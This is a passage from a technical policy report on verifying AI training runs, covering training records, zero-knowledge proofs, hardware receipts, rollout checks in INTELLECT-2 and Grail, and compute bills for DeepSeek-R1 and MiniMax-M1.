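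The developer can be caught only through the model it deploys, whose weights no longer match the end of the chain. The verifier has to compute the fingerprints of those weights and look for them in the record. In Liu and Sharma's system, the verifier repeats the sketch, recomputes a hash of the complete checkpoint and compares a sample of individual weights with the values in the record.

This comparison is easy when a company publishes its weights. When customers can reach a model only through the company's servers, outsiders have no file to compare, and the system does not cover that case. An inspector would need access to the servers that answer customers and would have to repeat the comparison after every update. Companies may also convert the weights to a more compact format after training, which would change the hash. The developer would then have to supply the original weights and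 let the inspector repeat the conversion.

The beginning of the record has a similar problem. Liu and Sharma allow a run to start from an existing model, because otherwise nobody could use the system for fine-tuning, and they guarantee nothing about what that model has already learned. A company could therefore start recording after the agentic stage. Jia and colleagues suggested requiring a record for the starting weights too, and for the weights before those, back to a random initialization.

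If both ends are fixed, an inspector could be fairly confident that the declaration covers all of a model's training. Teacher models, such as the nine behind Kimi K3, would still need their own records.

### Proofs that hide the recipe

Companies may refuse to show inspectors their training methods, especially inspectors from a rival country. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Analysts had estimated that proving a training run this way would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could cut the developer's extra cost to a few percent.

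Their design covers pre-training. Before the run, the developer writes an exact specification of a training step, including the model's architecture, the number formats, the order of the data and the random seeds. It keeps this private and publishes only

h = H( H(specification), R(data), R(starting weights) )

R is the root of a Merkle tree, a single hash computed from a large collection of items. The developer can later prove that one item belongs to the collection without revealing the others.

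During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. The auditor also installs a passive device on the cables between servers to hash the traffic. Because the developer does not control that device, the developer can't simply invent a run and hash the made-up numbers.

Once the hashes are fixed, the auditor picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the calculation and feeds the values to a public checking program, which confirms that they match the hashes and that the arithmetic is right. The program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which outputs a proof of about 200 kilobytes. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing the specification, the data or the weights, and learns little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

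A developer could also commit to claims in advance, such as a ceiling on total compute or the absence of a reinforcement learning phase. Each proof would then confirm that the run was still within the claim. An authority with a rule on agents would want something close to this, but the claim covers only the run under observation. A company could make a truthful claim about pre-training and start reinforcement learning the next day.

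Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the extra cost to the developer at about 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time, so that the developer can reproduce any step. The team measured that part at 1.6 to 8.2 percent, but on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight GPUs, and estimated the rest. Checking one full step of the large model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, so the auditor would mostly check small pieces.

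An auditor who checks a random sample of 1,000 steps from a run of 100,000 would catch a single false step about 1 percent of the time. If 1 percent of all steps were false, the checks would miss all of them about once in 23,000 runs.

Several parts of the design do not exist yet. The biggest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that works out how each weight should change. Nobody has produced one for a complete language model in the number formats that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and set a first target of only a million parameters. If they hit a fundamental obstacle, they would have to rethink the protocol. The design also needs a device to hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second and a fixed way to match that traffic to the numbers in the calculation.

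The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the method could not have verified even its pre-training. The team lists extending the design to reinforcement learning as an open problem and suggests starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can compute the reward.

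### Signed receipts from the chips

Another approach is to build the verifier into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and sign statements about the work the AI chip did. Processors in many enclosures could combine their statements into one claim, such as that a model's training used less than a given amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. An enclosure would erase its signing key if someone tried to open it.

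The guarantee processor would do a similar job to the attestation program in Training Witnesses, but a developer would have to defeat a physical enclosure to interfere with it. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival governments could examine it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that verification hardware would take six to ten years to reach data centers, and that open designs would take even longer because countries would have to agree on them. They expect their own approach to take about three years. This comparison somewhat favors their approach, because the three years would lead to a proof of concept, while the six to ten years include installation across whole clusters.

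Even with better hardware, someone would have to decide what a receipt should contain. A receipt stating only that a run used reinforcement learning would not be very useful for a rule on agents, because it would not distinguish training on single answers from training on long tasks with tools. Shavit's figure for the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning has the same weakness. A useful receipt would need to report the number of tool calls per attempt. The guarantee processor might be able to count them, since tools usually run on other machines and their output would have to pass through the processor to reach the model. Someone would first have to write software that could recognize tool results in that data, even when the developer had disguised them.

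## Checking rollouts from untrusted machines: the INTELLECT-2 run

Proof-of-training schemes work best when the developer can fix the data before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, a developer can publish a hash of the tasks in advance, but not of the model's attempts at them. To trust a record of such a run, an inspector has to know that the model in training wrote the attempts and that they earned the rewards in the log.

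Prime Intellect faced a similar problem in 2025, when it trained its INTELLECT-2 model on rollouts from strangers' computers. Its solutions are among the few that anyone has tried in a real run.

### Can an inspector re-run data that the model generated?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways for rival states to check each other's AI projects. One is to re-run random samples of a declared computation, with extra checks against forged records. Baker and colleagues note that one of those checks, the random data order that Choi and colleagues introduced, fails when the model generates data during training, as in reinforcement learning.

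Their objection does not rule out re-running samples of a reinforcement learning run, and they think an inspector may be able to close the gap by examining how the developer generated the data. They also think a model's written output can be reproduced with little overhead, provided the developer records the random seeds and processes the same requests in the same batches.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose zero-knowledge design covers only pre-training so far, list five additions that they think would extend it to reinforcement learning:

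1. The developer commits to the random seed of every rollout.
2. The proof confirms that each stored rollout is the text that the committed weights and seed produce.
3. The developer commits to any reference model.
4. The developer commits to the way it computes rewards.
5. The proof covers the clipping rule in the weight update.

At each position, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and software picks one at random according to the scores. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same seed. If the hardware always rounds the same way, the weights, prompt and seed determine the answer, so a developer could not substitute another text.

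Some recipes penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference model, which is a frozen earlier copy of itself. A developer who secretly swapped in a different reference could pull the weights toward that one instead. A fixed reward rule, such as "all tests pass", can go straight into the committed specification. If another trained model gives the reward, that model needs its own training record.

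Clipping needs a check because it decides which tokens affect the update at all. INTELLECT-2's trainer used this expression for each token:

min( min(r, 4) × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

Here r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, A is the advantage, and "clip" moves r to the nearest value between 0.8 and 1.2. If A = 1 and r = 1.5, the expression equals 1.2, and a small change in r doesn't change it, so the token has no effect on the weights. If A = −1 and r = 3, the expression equals −3, and the token does affect the weights. If A = −1 and r = 10, the expression stays at −4, and the token again has no effect. A proof has to establish which case applied to each sampled token.

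The two papers differ mainly in how exact the evidence must be. Baker and colleagues would accept approximate reproduction together with several other checks, but concede that nobody knows which checks are enough. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want every number to match exactly. They call their additions extensions rather than a redesign, but have not built them.

Committed seeds also leave a gap if the developer chooses them. It could generate rollouts from thousands of seeds and commit to the seeds whose rollouts it likes. Baker and colleagues mention a remedy in a footnote, which is to make the output depend on a value that the inspector supplies. A rule could combine the two ideas:

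seed = H( hash of current weights, task, attempt number, v )

where H is a hash function and v is a random number that the inspector reveals only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer would then commit to each batch of rollouts before the update that uses it. The data would still not exist at the start of the run, but the developer could no longer change it by the time it affected the model. An inspector who replayed the update, as the Training Witnesses software does, would get different weights if the developer had added undeclared rollouts to the batch.

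Doing all this in zero knowledge would be slow. One system needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes newer systems that prove a whole generated text at once instead of repeating the work for every token.

### Who generated the rollouts and who checked them

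*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical approach by Prime Intellect. The team started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and trained it on about 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 short Python programming problems. Anyone with at least four RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card, could contribute computing power, according to Prime Intellect's launch post, also titled *INTELLECT-2*.

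The volunteers' machines only generated rollouts. Prime Intellect kept the training itself, and the validators that checked the rollouts, on machines it trusted. Each round went as follows:

1. The trainer published new weights, a 62-gigabyte file that took an average of 14 minutes to reach everyone.
2. Each volunteer's machine computed a hash of its copy and compared it with the trainer's.
3. The machine attempted the problems assigned to it, calculated the rewards, and uploaded the results with a fingerprint of the computation. For programming problems, it also ran the tests.
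4. Validators checked a random subset of the uploads, usually within a minute.
5. The trainer used the files that passed. If a file failed, the system penalised the machine that had sent it and removed that machine from the pool.

Validators applied six checks:

| Check | What had to be true | Cheating it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The fingerprint matches the correct model | A smaller or altered model |
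| Ending | The text reaches the maximum length, or ends with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1 | Stopping early to save work |
| Token sampling | The chosen tokens have a normal spread of probabilities | Writing with a small model and fingerprinting with the correct one |
| Problem selection | The problems are the ones the machine's seed assigns | Choosing easy or already solved problems |
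| Value bounds | Rewards and advantages fall within a set range | Absurd values |
| File format | The trainer can load the file | Files that crash the trainer |

The run shows that training can go ahead with these checks in place. But Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how many files failed, so the run is poor evidence of how well the checks work against someone determined to cheat.

The checks on rewards were the weakest. None of the six checks in the table recalculated a reward, so a machine could have reported a 1 for a wrong answer and stayed within the permitted range. The seed determined only which problems a machine received, so a volunteer could also have generated ten answers to a problem and submitted the best ones without being caught by any of the six.

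Prime Intellect was protecting its own trainer from volunteers who might want credit for work they had not done. An inspector enforcing a rule on agents would instead be checking the developer, who would own the trainer, the validators and the machines that generate the rollouts, so the inspector would have to run the validators. Running them requires the weights that generated each rollout, which in this run were at least two updates old by the time the trainer used the rollout. Prime Intellect's distribution servers kept only the last five versions. A developer would have to archive every version and label each rollout with the version that generated it.

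INTELLECT-2's trainer calculated the tokens' old probabilities itself, because the ones from the generating software were numerically unstable. An inspector with the weights could do the same and run the clipping check without relying on the developer's log. But rollout files that lack stored probabilities would not necessarily have come from an evaluation.

### What a TOPLOC fingerprint proves

The computation check uses a method called TOPLOC. As a model processes a token, its final layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Different models produce different hidden states for the same text, so these numbers can identify the model. Saving them all would take too much space. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 32 tokens need

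32 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 262 kilobytes

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the size, by keeping only the 128 largest values and their positions and encoding them as a polynomial. An answer of 10,000 tokens, the longest target length in INTELLECT-2's main run, needs about 81 kilobytes of fingerprints. Making them slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1 percent.

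To check a fingerprint, a validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the hidden states, again with some tolerance for rounding. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, since the validator processes all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. However, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that TOPLOC's single threshold misses small deviations such as quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

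They also point out a more basic limit of any such method. The fingerprint proves that the hidden states belong to the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A person could type out a solution, run it through the correct model and get a perfect fingerprint. A developer subject to a rule on agents could likewise present a stronger model's transcripts as its own model's rollouts, and TOPLOC alone would not detect this. The substitution matters if the rule treats imitation and reinforcement learning differently.

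Karvonen and colleagues propose a second method, Token-DiFR, to check how the tokens were chosen. It relies on a common way of picking tokens, in which the software adds random noise to each token's score and takes the highest total:

chosen token = the token with the largest (score + temperature × noise)

The temperature controls how random the choice of token is. If the developer and the inspector share the seed, they get the same noise, so the inspector can work out which token the model should have picked. In experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest typically had only two or three plausible alternatives.

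The inspector takes the recorded text as given and checks at each position whether the next token is the right one. Regenerating the whole text from the beginning would be unreliable, because one different token can change everything after it. Even at 98 percent agreement per token, the chance of reproducing 300 tokens in a row is only 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. A solution written by a person or another model would soon fail the token-by-token check, because the shared noise would often have led to different words. Token-DiFR therefore provides an approximate version of the rollout check that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want, without requiring chips that always round the same way.

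### Grail and the attacks it met

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a later system of the same kind, built on Bittensor, a network that pays people for contributing computing power. Participants called miners generate rollouts, validators check them, and a central trainer updates the model. The system trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, and the model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 12.7 to 47.6 percent.

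Its fingerprint takes 4 bytes per token, about half the size of TOPLOC's. For each token that a validator challenges, the software takes the 32 largest values in the hidden state, rounds them into coarse groups, multiplies each by a random number and adds the results. The total has 121,921 possible values, of which the validator accepts at most 201. Templar Research calculates that a miner who guesses has a 0.16 percent chance of passing at one position and about a 1 in 2¹⁴⁸ chance of passing at all 16 challenged positions. This treats every total as equally likely. Sums of random numbers cluster around zero, so a miner who guessed near zero would do better, but 16 correct guesses would still be extremely unlikely.

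Early in the deployment, Templar Research found miners getting around the fingerprint in two ways. Some wrote answers with a smaller model and then ran the text through the correct one to make the fingerprint, the weakness that Karvonen and colleagues describe. Others altered the first few tokens of an answer to insert the solution. The model then didn't need to work through the problem, so answers became much shorter.

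Validators now also examine the probabilities that the correct model gives to the tokens in the answer. The most useful figure was the 10th percentile of these probabilities, which drops when another model wrote the text. Validators also calculate it separately for the start of the answer, in case only that part was altered. The test sometimes flags honest work, so a miner is penalized only if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail. A failed fingerprint, by contrast, leads to an immediate ban of about two hours. An authority would need a similar distinction, because one odd trajectory is weak evidence of fraud. Templar Research says it has not formally ruled out some attacks, including speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

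Grail improves on INTELLECT-2 by having its validators recalculate the reward and confirm that the miner worked on the assigned problem. But the trainer uses each batch of rollouts while the validators are still checking it, so a dishonest miner can influence about six minutes of training before anyone notices. Templar Research found that this did not destabilise learning, but an inspector who wanted a clean record would have to require that validators check rollouts before the trainer uses them, or at least require a log of the bad rollouts that got through.

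*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes the same proof in a system that trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and short Python tasks. As with INTELLECT-2, verifiers had to check only the model's own text and the reward in each rollout. Both Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) and the technical report list training with tools as future work.

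### A trajectory with ten tool calls

An agent's trajectory also contains text that the model did not write. Suppose a model makes ten tool calls to fix a bug in a Python library, and the developer has kept the container image, the weights, the seeds and the full log.

| Call | What the model does | Can an inspector recompute the result? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | Yes |
| 2 | Reads a source file | Yes |
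| 3 | Runs the failing test | Yes, apart from details such as the running time |
| 4 | Searches the web for the error message | No, the search results may have changed |
| 5 | Opens one of the pages | No, unless someone kept a trustworthy copy |
| 6 | Installs a package | Only if the exact version is still available |
| 7 | Edits the source file | Yes |
| 8 | Starts a local server, waits five seconds and sends it a request | Not reliably, since a slower machine may not be ready in time |
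| 9 | Asks a commercial AI model to review the change | No |
| 10 | Runs all the tests | Yes, if call 6 gave the same package |

The inspector can check the model's side of all ten calls. For each call, the inspector runs the correct weights on everything in the log up to that point, including the tool results, and tests whether the model would have written the next command. The log has to include the exact text the model saw, even for results the inspector can recompute, because a different running time in call 3 could change what the model wrote next.

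This is most of what an inspector needs to check a rule on agents. If the inspector confirms that the model wrote ten commands, each after reading the previous result, that shows the rollout was agentic, regardless of what the web page in call 5 really contained.

The checks could also expose a shortened log. Suppose a developer declares a limit of 20 calls but lets the model make 60 and logs only some of them. If the log stops after 10, INTELLECT-2's ending check would flag it for lacking a proper ending. If it stops at exactly 20, it looks like an attempt that ran out of calls. But if the log records a reward for success, the inspector can run the tests on the code as of call 20, and they will probably fail because the model had not finished the repair.

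A false tool result is harder to catch. The developer could insert a complete solution, perhaps written by a stronger model, into the logged web page in call 5. The model would copy it in call 7, and the tests would pass in call 10. The check on the model's tokens would also pass, because the model would respond to that page that way. The inspector would record a success at research and repair when the model had only copied an answer.

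Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, show that zero-knowledge proofs cannot in general cover computations that rely on outside answers, such as those from the web, a human judge or a laboratory experiment. The proofs can cover these computations if the outside source cryptographically signs each answer. The search company in call 4 and the AI company in call 9 could plausibly sign their replies. Most websites would not, and an ordinary secure connection gives the visitor no proof of a page's content that would convince anyone else. Even with signed replies, a developer could ask the same question many times and log only the reply it preferred.

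The developer could save a copy of the sandbox after each call made inside it. An inspector could then pick call 7, load the copy saved after call 6, run the edit and compare the result with the copy saved after call 7, much as proof-of-learning re-runs the training between two checkpoints. The developer would also have to keep the package file from call 6, since a different version could change every later result. Replaying the commands need not take long, since running commands can take up only a small part of a sandbox's lifetime, as in Kimi K3's training.

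The inspector would also need the loss mask, because the log alone doesn't show how the trajectory affected the weights. The mask in *VeriGraph* (2026), a recipe for training data-analysis agents, excludes tool results, as Nvidia's does. It also excludes every attempt that ran out of turns before submitting an answer or never made a successful tool call.

The reward in this example is easy to recompute because the tests are ordinary software. But test results for the same patch can vary with conditions, as they did in Amazon's system, so an inspector should run the tests several times before accusing anyone of reporting a false reward. If a language model judges the result, as in the wiki-search environment, the inspector also needs the judge's weights and seed. If the judge is a commercial model that its owner has since withdrawn, the logged verdict is the only evidence left.

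## Checking a recipe against its compute bill: DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1

Even if every trajectory that a developer hands over is genuine, the trajectories may not explain all the computing time the developer paid for. An inspector can test this with simple bookkeeping:

chips × hours = declared stages + stated remainder

The left side comes from invoices, leases or a data center's own records. On the right, the developer lists the chip-hours that each training stage used. The remainder covers everything else, such as experiments, crashes, evaluations and idle time. A company that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days has 720,000 chip-hours to account for. If its declared stages used 600,000, it has to explain the other 120,000. The total would include any undeclared run on those chips.

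### From tokens to chip-hours

The developer also supplies the figures for each stage, so the inspector needs a way to rebuild them. The usual starting point is the number of tokens. If N is the number of active parameters, meaning those that the model uses for each token, then approximately

FLOP to generate a token = 2N

FLOP to train on a token = 6N

To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Training adds backpropagation, which takes about four more operations per active parameter, giving the 6 in the European Commission's formula.

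Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters makes a million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each, or 5 × 10^10 tokens. Generating them takes 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP and training on them takes 9.6 × 10^21. The total is about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a little above the 10^22 reporting threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With a quarter fewer rollouts, the developer would not have to report the run.

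By this count, generation is a quarter of the computation, but it can take most of the chip-hours. Nvidia's H100 chip and the H800, its version for the Chinese market, can do at most roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. In training, a chip processes all the tokens of a finished text together and might reach 30 percent of that speed. In generation, it has to finish one token before it can start the next, and it spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. If it reaches 5 percent, generation in the example takes about 18,000 chip-hours and training about 9,000. The 30 and 5 percent figures are assumptions, but generation's resulting two-thirds share of chip-hours is realistic. In Nvidia's *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL*, generation makes up 65 to 72 percent of reinforcement learning workloads on models with 8 billion parameters, and the share grows with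 model size.

Generation also takes more compute when the trainer discards much of the output. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the INTELLECT-2 run spent about 4.5 times as many FLOP on generation as on training. The formulas predict a ratio of only one third if the trainer uses each token once. The ratio was higher largely because the trainer skipped groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, and the volunteers' machines kept generating until they had filled a batch with useful ones. Taken literally, the reported ratio means that the machines generated about 13 tokens for each token used in training. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to rise as tasks get harder and successes become rarer. At 4.5 to 1, the example run would need 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the treaty's reporting line, if the treaty counted generation.

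### DeepSeek's bill

Two Chinese companies published costs for large reinforcement learning runs in 2025. The table's chip-hours for MiniMax's model are its published chip count multiplied by its published training time.

| Stage | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 512 H800s, about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1 | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
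| DeepSeek-R1 | 512 H800s, about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| DeepSeek total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning | 512 H800s, three weeks | 258,000 | $534,700 |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, and R1, which it trained with alternating stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The tasks were mostly questions with one answer, so neither model is a clear case of agentic training. But the paper is a good test of the method because it reports both the compute used and many details of the recipe.

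The arithmetic is consistent: 512 chips for 198 hours is 101,376 chip-hours, and the cost assumes $2 per chip-hour. The time for R1 is less precise than it looks, because DeepSeek gives it as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four days is 96 hours. The extra 16 hours would add about 8,200 chip-hours, more than the total listed for fine-tuning data.

R1-Zero's training had 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. The model has 37 billion active parameters. The paper shows the average answer length only as a curve on a graph. If the average was 8,000 tokens, the run took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost the same as the worked example. At the speeds assumed there, the run should have needed about 26,000 chip-hours, but DeepSeek reports 101,000.

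Longer answers alone probably don't explain the gap. They would have had to average about 31,000 tokens, close to the 32,768-token cap DeepSeek set for the first 8,200 updates. The chips were probably much slower than assumed, partly because the software moved models in and out of their memory between phases. An outsider can't rule out that the chips also did other work. A full declaration would give the average answer length, the time spent in each phase and the measured chip speed. Together, these would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of four to a range an inspector could use.

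The chip-hour figure for R1 is harder to reconstruct because it combines two stages of reinforcement learning and apparently the fine-tuning as well. The second reinforcement learning stage had 1,700 updates, which would have taken 17,000 of the 41,000 chip-hours at R1-Zero's pace of about 10 per update. The fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and two or three passes through them would take another 2,000 to 3,000 chip-hours at the assumed training speed. That leaves roughly 22,000 for the first reinforcement learning stage, enough for about 2,200 updates. DeepSeek doesn't give the actual number of updates for that stage, so nobody can check whether anything is missing.

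Recalculating a run's compute can also expose problems in the recipe. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates used 32 questions each, or about 333,000 in total, which the paper equates to 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a dataset of 208,000 questions, but the reasoning tasks that DeepSeek lists add up to fewer than 90,000. The list may leave out some of R1-Zero's data, or the count of passes may be wrong. An inspector could ask DeepSeek to explain the difference.

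The bill also omits earlier work. It leaves out DeepSeek's trials of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips. It also leaves out the training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, 19 times as many as the whole R1 bill. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which describes a way of testing AI research tools, reports that one test statement gave this figure as "2,788M" chip-hours, a thousand times too high. A human annotator marked the statement as right, but an AI checker caught the mistake. Multiplying by the price would also have caught it, because the wrong figure comes to $5.6 billion at $2 per hour, while the statement gave the cost as $5.6 million.

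### MiniMax's bill

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a single cost for reinforcement learning, $534,700. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per hour, that would buy about 267,000 chip-hours. Running 512 chips for three weeks takes 258,000 chip-hours. A slightly higher price, or a run that lasted most of a day longer than three weeks, could explain the difference of about 9,000 chip-hours.

MiniMax trained the model on about 50,000 mathematics problems, 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems, 25,000 general tasks and "several thousand" software engineering tasks in sandboxes. Only the software engineering tasks look agentic, and the paper doesn't give the number of steps per attempt. If there were 5,000 such tasks and every task in the run used the same amount of compute, they took about 3 percent of the run, or 8,000 chip-hours. The part of the recipe that an authority would care about most could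 therefore fit within the nine thousand chip-hours of rounding in the word "weeks."

The inspector can't rebuild the run from token counts either, because the paper doesn't give the number of answers. It does give their maximum length, which MiniMax raised in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens.

The $534,700 excludes a much larger stage, in which MiniMax continued pre-training its existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens before the reinforcement learning. With 45.9 billion active parameters, that takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula, more than twice what the 512 chips could have done in three weeks at their theoretical top speed. MiniMax describes this stage openly and never presents the $534,700 as the cost of the whole model, but anyone who read only that figure would miss most of the computation.

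### Smaller but clearer accounts from 2026

The best examples of itemised compute accounts in 2026 come from small academic experiments. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes training one model to write summaries for a second, frozen model that solves the problems. A table in the paper gives both the time spent on training steps and the total time the researchers held the chips. The mathematics experiment used three H100s for 80 steps. Each step took 715 chip-seconds, but the total came to 809 chip-seconds per step, so 12 percent of the chip time went to something other than training steps. In the other four experiments, this share was between 1.5 and 8 percent. The whole mathematics run used only 18 chip-hours, and a 12 percent remainder on such a simple job suggests that an authority shouldn't expect large companies to account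 for every hour.

The same table lists the chips that trained the first model separately from those that ran the frozen one. A third to a half of the chips never updated weights, although the training depended on them. An inspector who looked only for weight updates would have concluded that these chips were serving a model to users.

Failed ideas can make the remainder much bigger. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on language models that reuse their layers, reports about 3,700 chip-hours for its main experiments and about 7,000 for variants that the researchers tried and left out. The first number is easy to check because the paper lists the chip-hours for each model size, which add up to 3,734. The paper provides no similar way to check the second. This was pre-training, not reinforcement learning, but it shows that honest researchers can spend two-thirds of their computing time on work that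 never appears in a recipe.

When a developer doesn't publish how much compute a run used, outsiders can sometimes estimate it. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the compute used in several other groups' runs. One group had published the time per step and the number of steps, so multiplying them gives the running time. Another had published no running times, so the comparison relies on an estimate from its public training scripts. Such an estimate is better than nothing, but a company could hide a training stage by leaving it out of the scripts.

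An authority should ask for chip-hours by chip type, because prices vary too much for dollars to be a reliable measure of compute. One project in that comparison reported 3,800 A100-hours for about $4,500, or $1.18 per hour. *Follow the Winners* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates $25,000 to $35,000 for about 6,000 hours on a mixture of A100s and H100s, or $4 to $6 per hour.

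### What agentic runs add to the bill

*Follow the Winners* reports compute for three main sets of experiments. A puzzle game took about 3,400 chip-hours and simulated robots about 1,400. The third set trained a language model to use a search engine, and the paper gives no separate figure for it, only "the remainder," which comes to about 1,200. This was the only set in which a language model called an outside tool, and it also needed extra GPUs to host the search tool.

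Most tools run on ordinary processors (CPUs), and most environments run on separate servers without GPUs, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025). A compute bill in GPU-hours, like those of DeepSeek and MiniMax, omits that work. An authority should ask for CPU-hours as a separate line, even if the amounts are as small as in most of Amazon's coding runs.

Slow tools also waste GPU time. Suppose each of the million rollouts in the worked example makes 100 tool calls, and each call takes three seconds. The rollouts then spend a total of 83,000 hours waiting. If each chip handles 32 rollouts at once, the waiting could tie up as much as 2,600 chip-hours, or about a tenth of the example's total compute. Good software gives the chip other rollouts to work on in the meantime, so the true figure depends on how well the developer schedules the work.

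The largest uncertainty is how often the model has to reread its history. After every tool call, the model needs everything that has happened so far. Software normally keeps the model's intermediate results in memory, so the model only has to process the new text. If the software discards them to save space, the model has to reread the whole history. If this happens after every call, a 50,000-token rollout with 100 calls that each add 500 tokens involves reading about 2.5 million tokens. For the million rollouts, that is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 12 times the total for the original example. An inspector therefore has to know how often the software could reuse earlier results.

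The 2N formula also becomes less accurate as texts grow longer, because it leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In most models, that computation grows with the length of the text. MiniMax designed M1 to avoid much of this growth. The formula implies that M1 needs about 24 percent more FLOP per token than DeepSeek-R1, because M1 has more active parameters. But MiniMax calculates that M1 needs only about a quarter as many FLOP as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. If so, the formula understates the compute DeepSeek-R1 uses to generate a text of that length by a factor of about five. Agentic rollouts are often long, so the formula is least reliable for the runs an authority would most want to check.

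### What the remainder can hide

Generating rollouts uses the same kind of software and chips as serving customers, so an inspector can't tell the two apart by which machines did the work. Companies have to own enough chips for their busiest hours, so they normally have spare capacity at other times. Patel and AJ report that at least one laboratory uses this capacity to generate training data. The inspector could add up the tokens customers paid for and roughly estimate how many chip-hours they should have taken. A company that sold very few tokens but kept its serving chips busy all night would have to explain the difference.

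Company size also matters. A company with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If it accounts for 95 percent of them, a higher share than some of the small experiments managed, 4.4 million are left unexplained. The worked example needed about 27,000, so the company could hide more than 160 such runs in the unexplained hours.

Requiring job logs for the remainder and checking some of them would be more useful than demanding a smaller remainder, which would only encourage companies to invent explanations. If the inspector picked 500 chip-hours at random from the 4.4 million, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one belonged to a hidden run of 27,000 chip-hours. The inspector would then have to recognise the run from its log, which the developer might have labelled "evaluation". For each chosen hour, the developer should therefore also provide the job's settings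 and output, and say whether the job saved new weights.

More detailed accounts also reveal more secrets. An essay in War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. It argues that every extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information, while limiting the exposure leaves doubt about compliance. A compute bill that lists each stage separately shows a rival how a company divides its effort, while a single total reveals little but can hide an agentic stage. An outside auditor could see the full bill and report only whether it adds up, but rival governments would have to agree on the auditor.

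### Would limiting chips to inference stop the training?

Some proposals would avoid classifying every job by restricting certain chips to inference, which means running finished models. If that worked, it would rule out all training on those chips, including agentic reinforcement learning. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the institute behind the draft treaty, notes that most chips that run AI can also train it, so states would need a way to verify companies' claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that works on such checks, lists "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims that could become provable.

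*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more sceptical. Many proposed checks limit how much data servers can exchange, because ordinary training sends huge updates between machines and inference mostly sends text. But reinforcement learning is mostly inference, so a developer could generate rollouts on the 95 percent of its chips that inspectors watch and calculate the weight updates on a hidden 5 percent.

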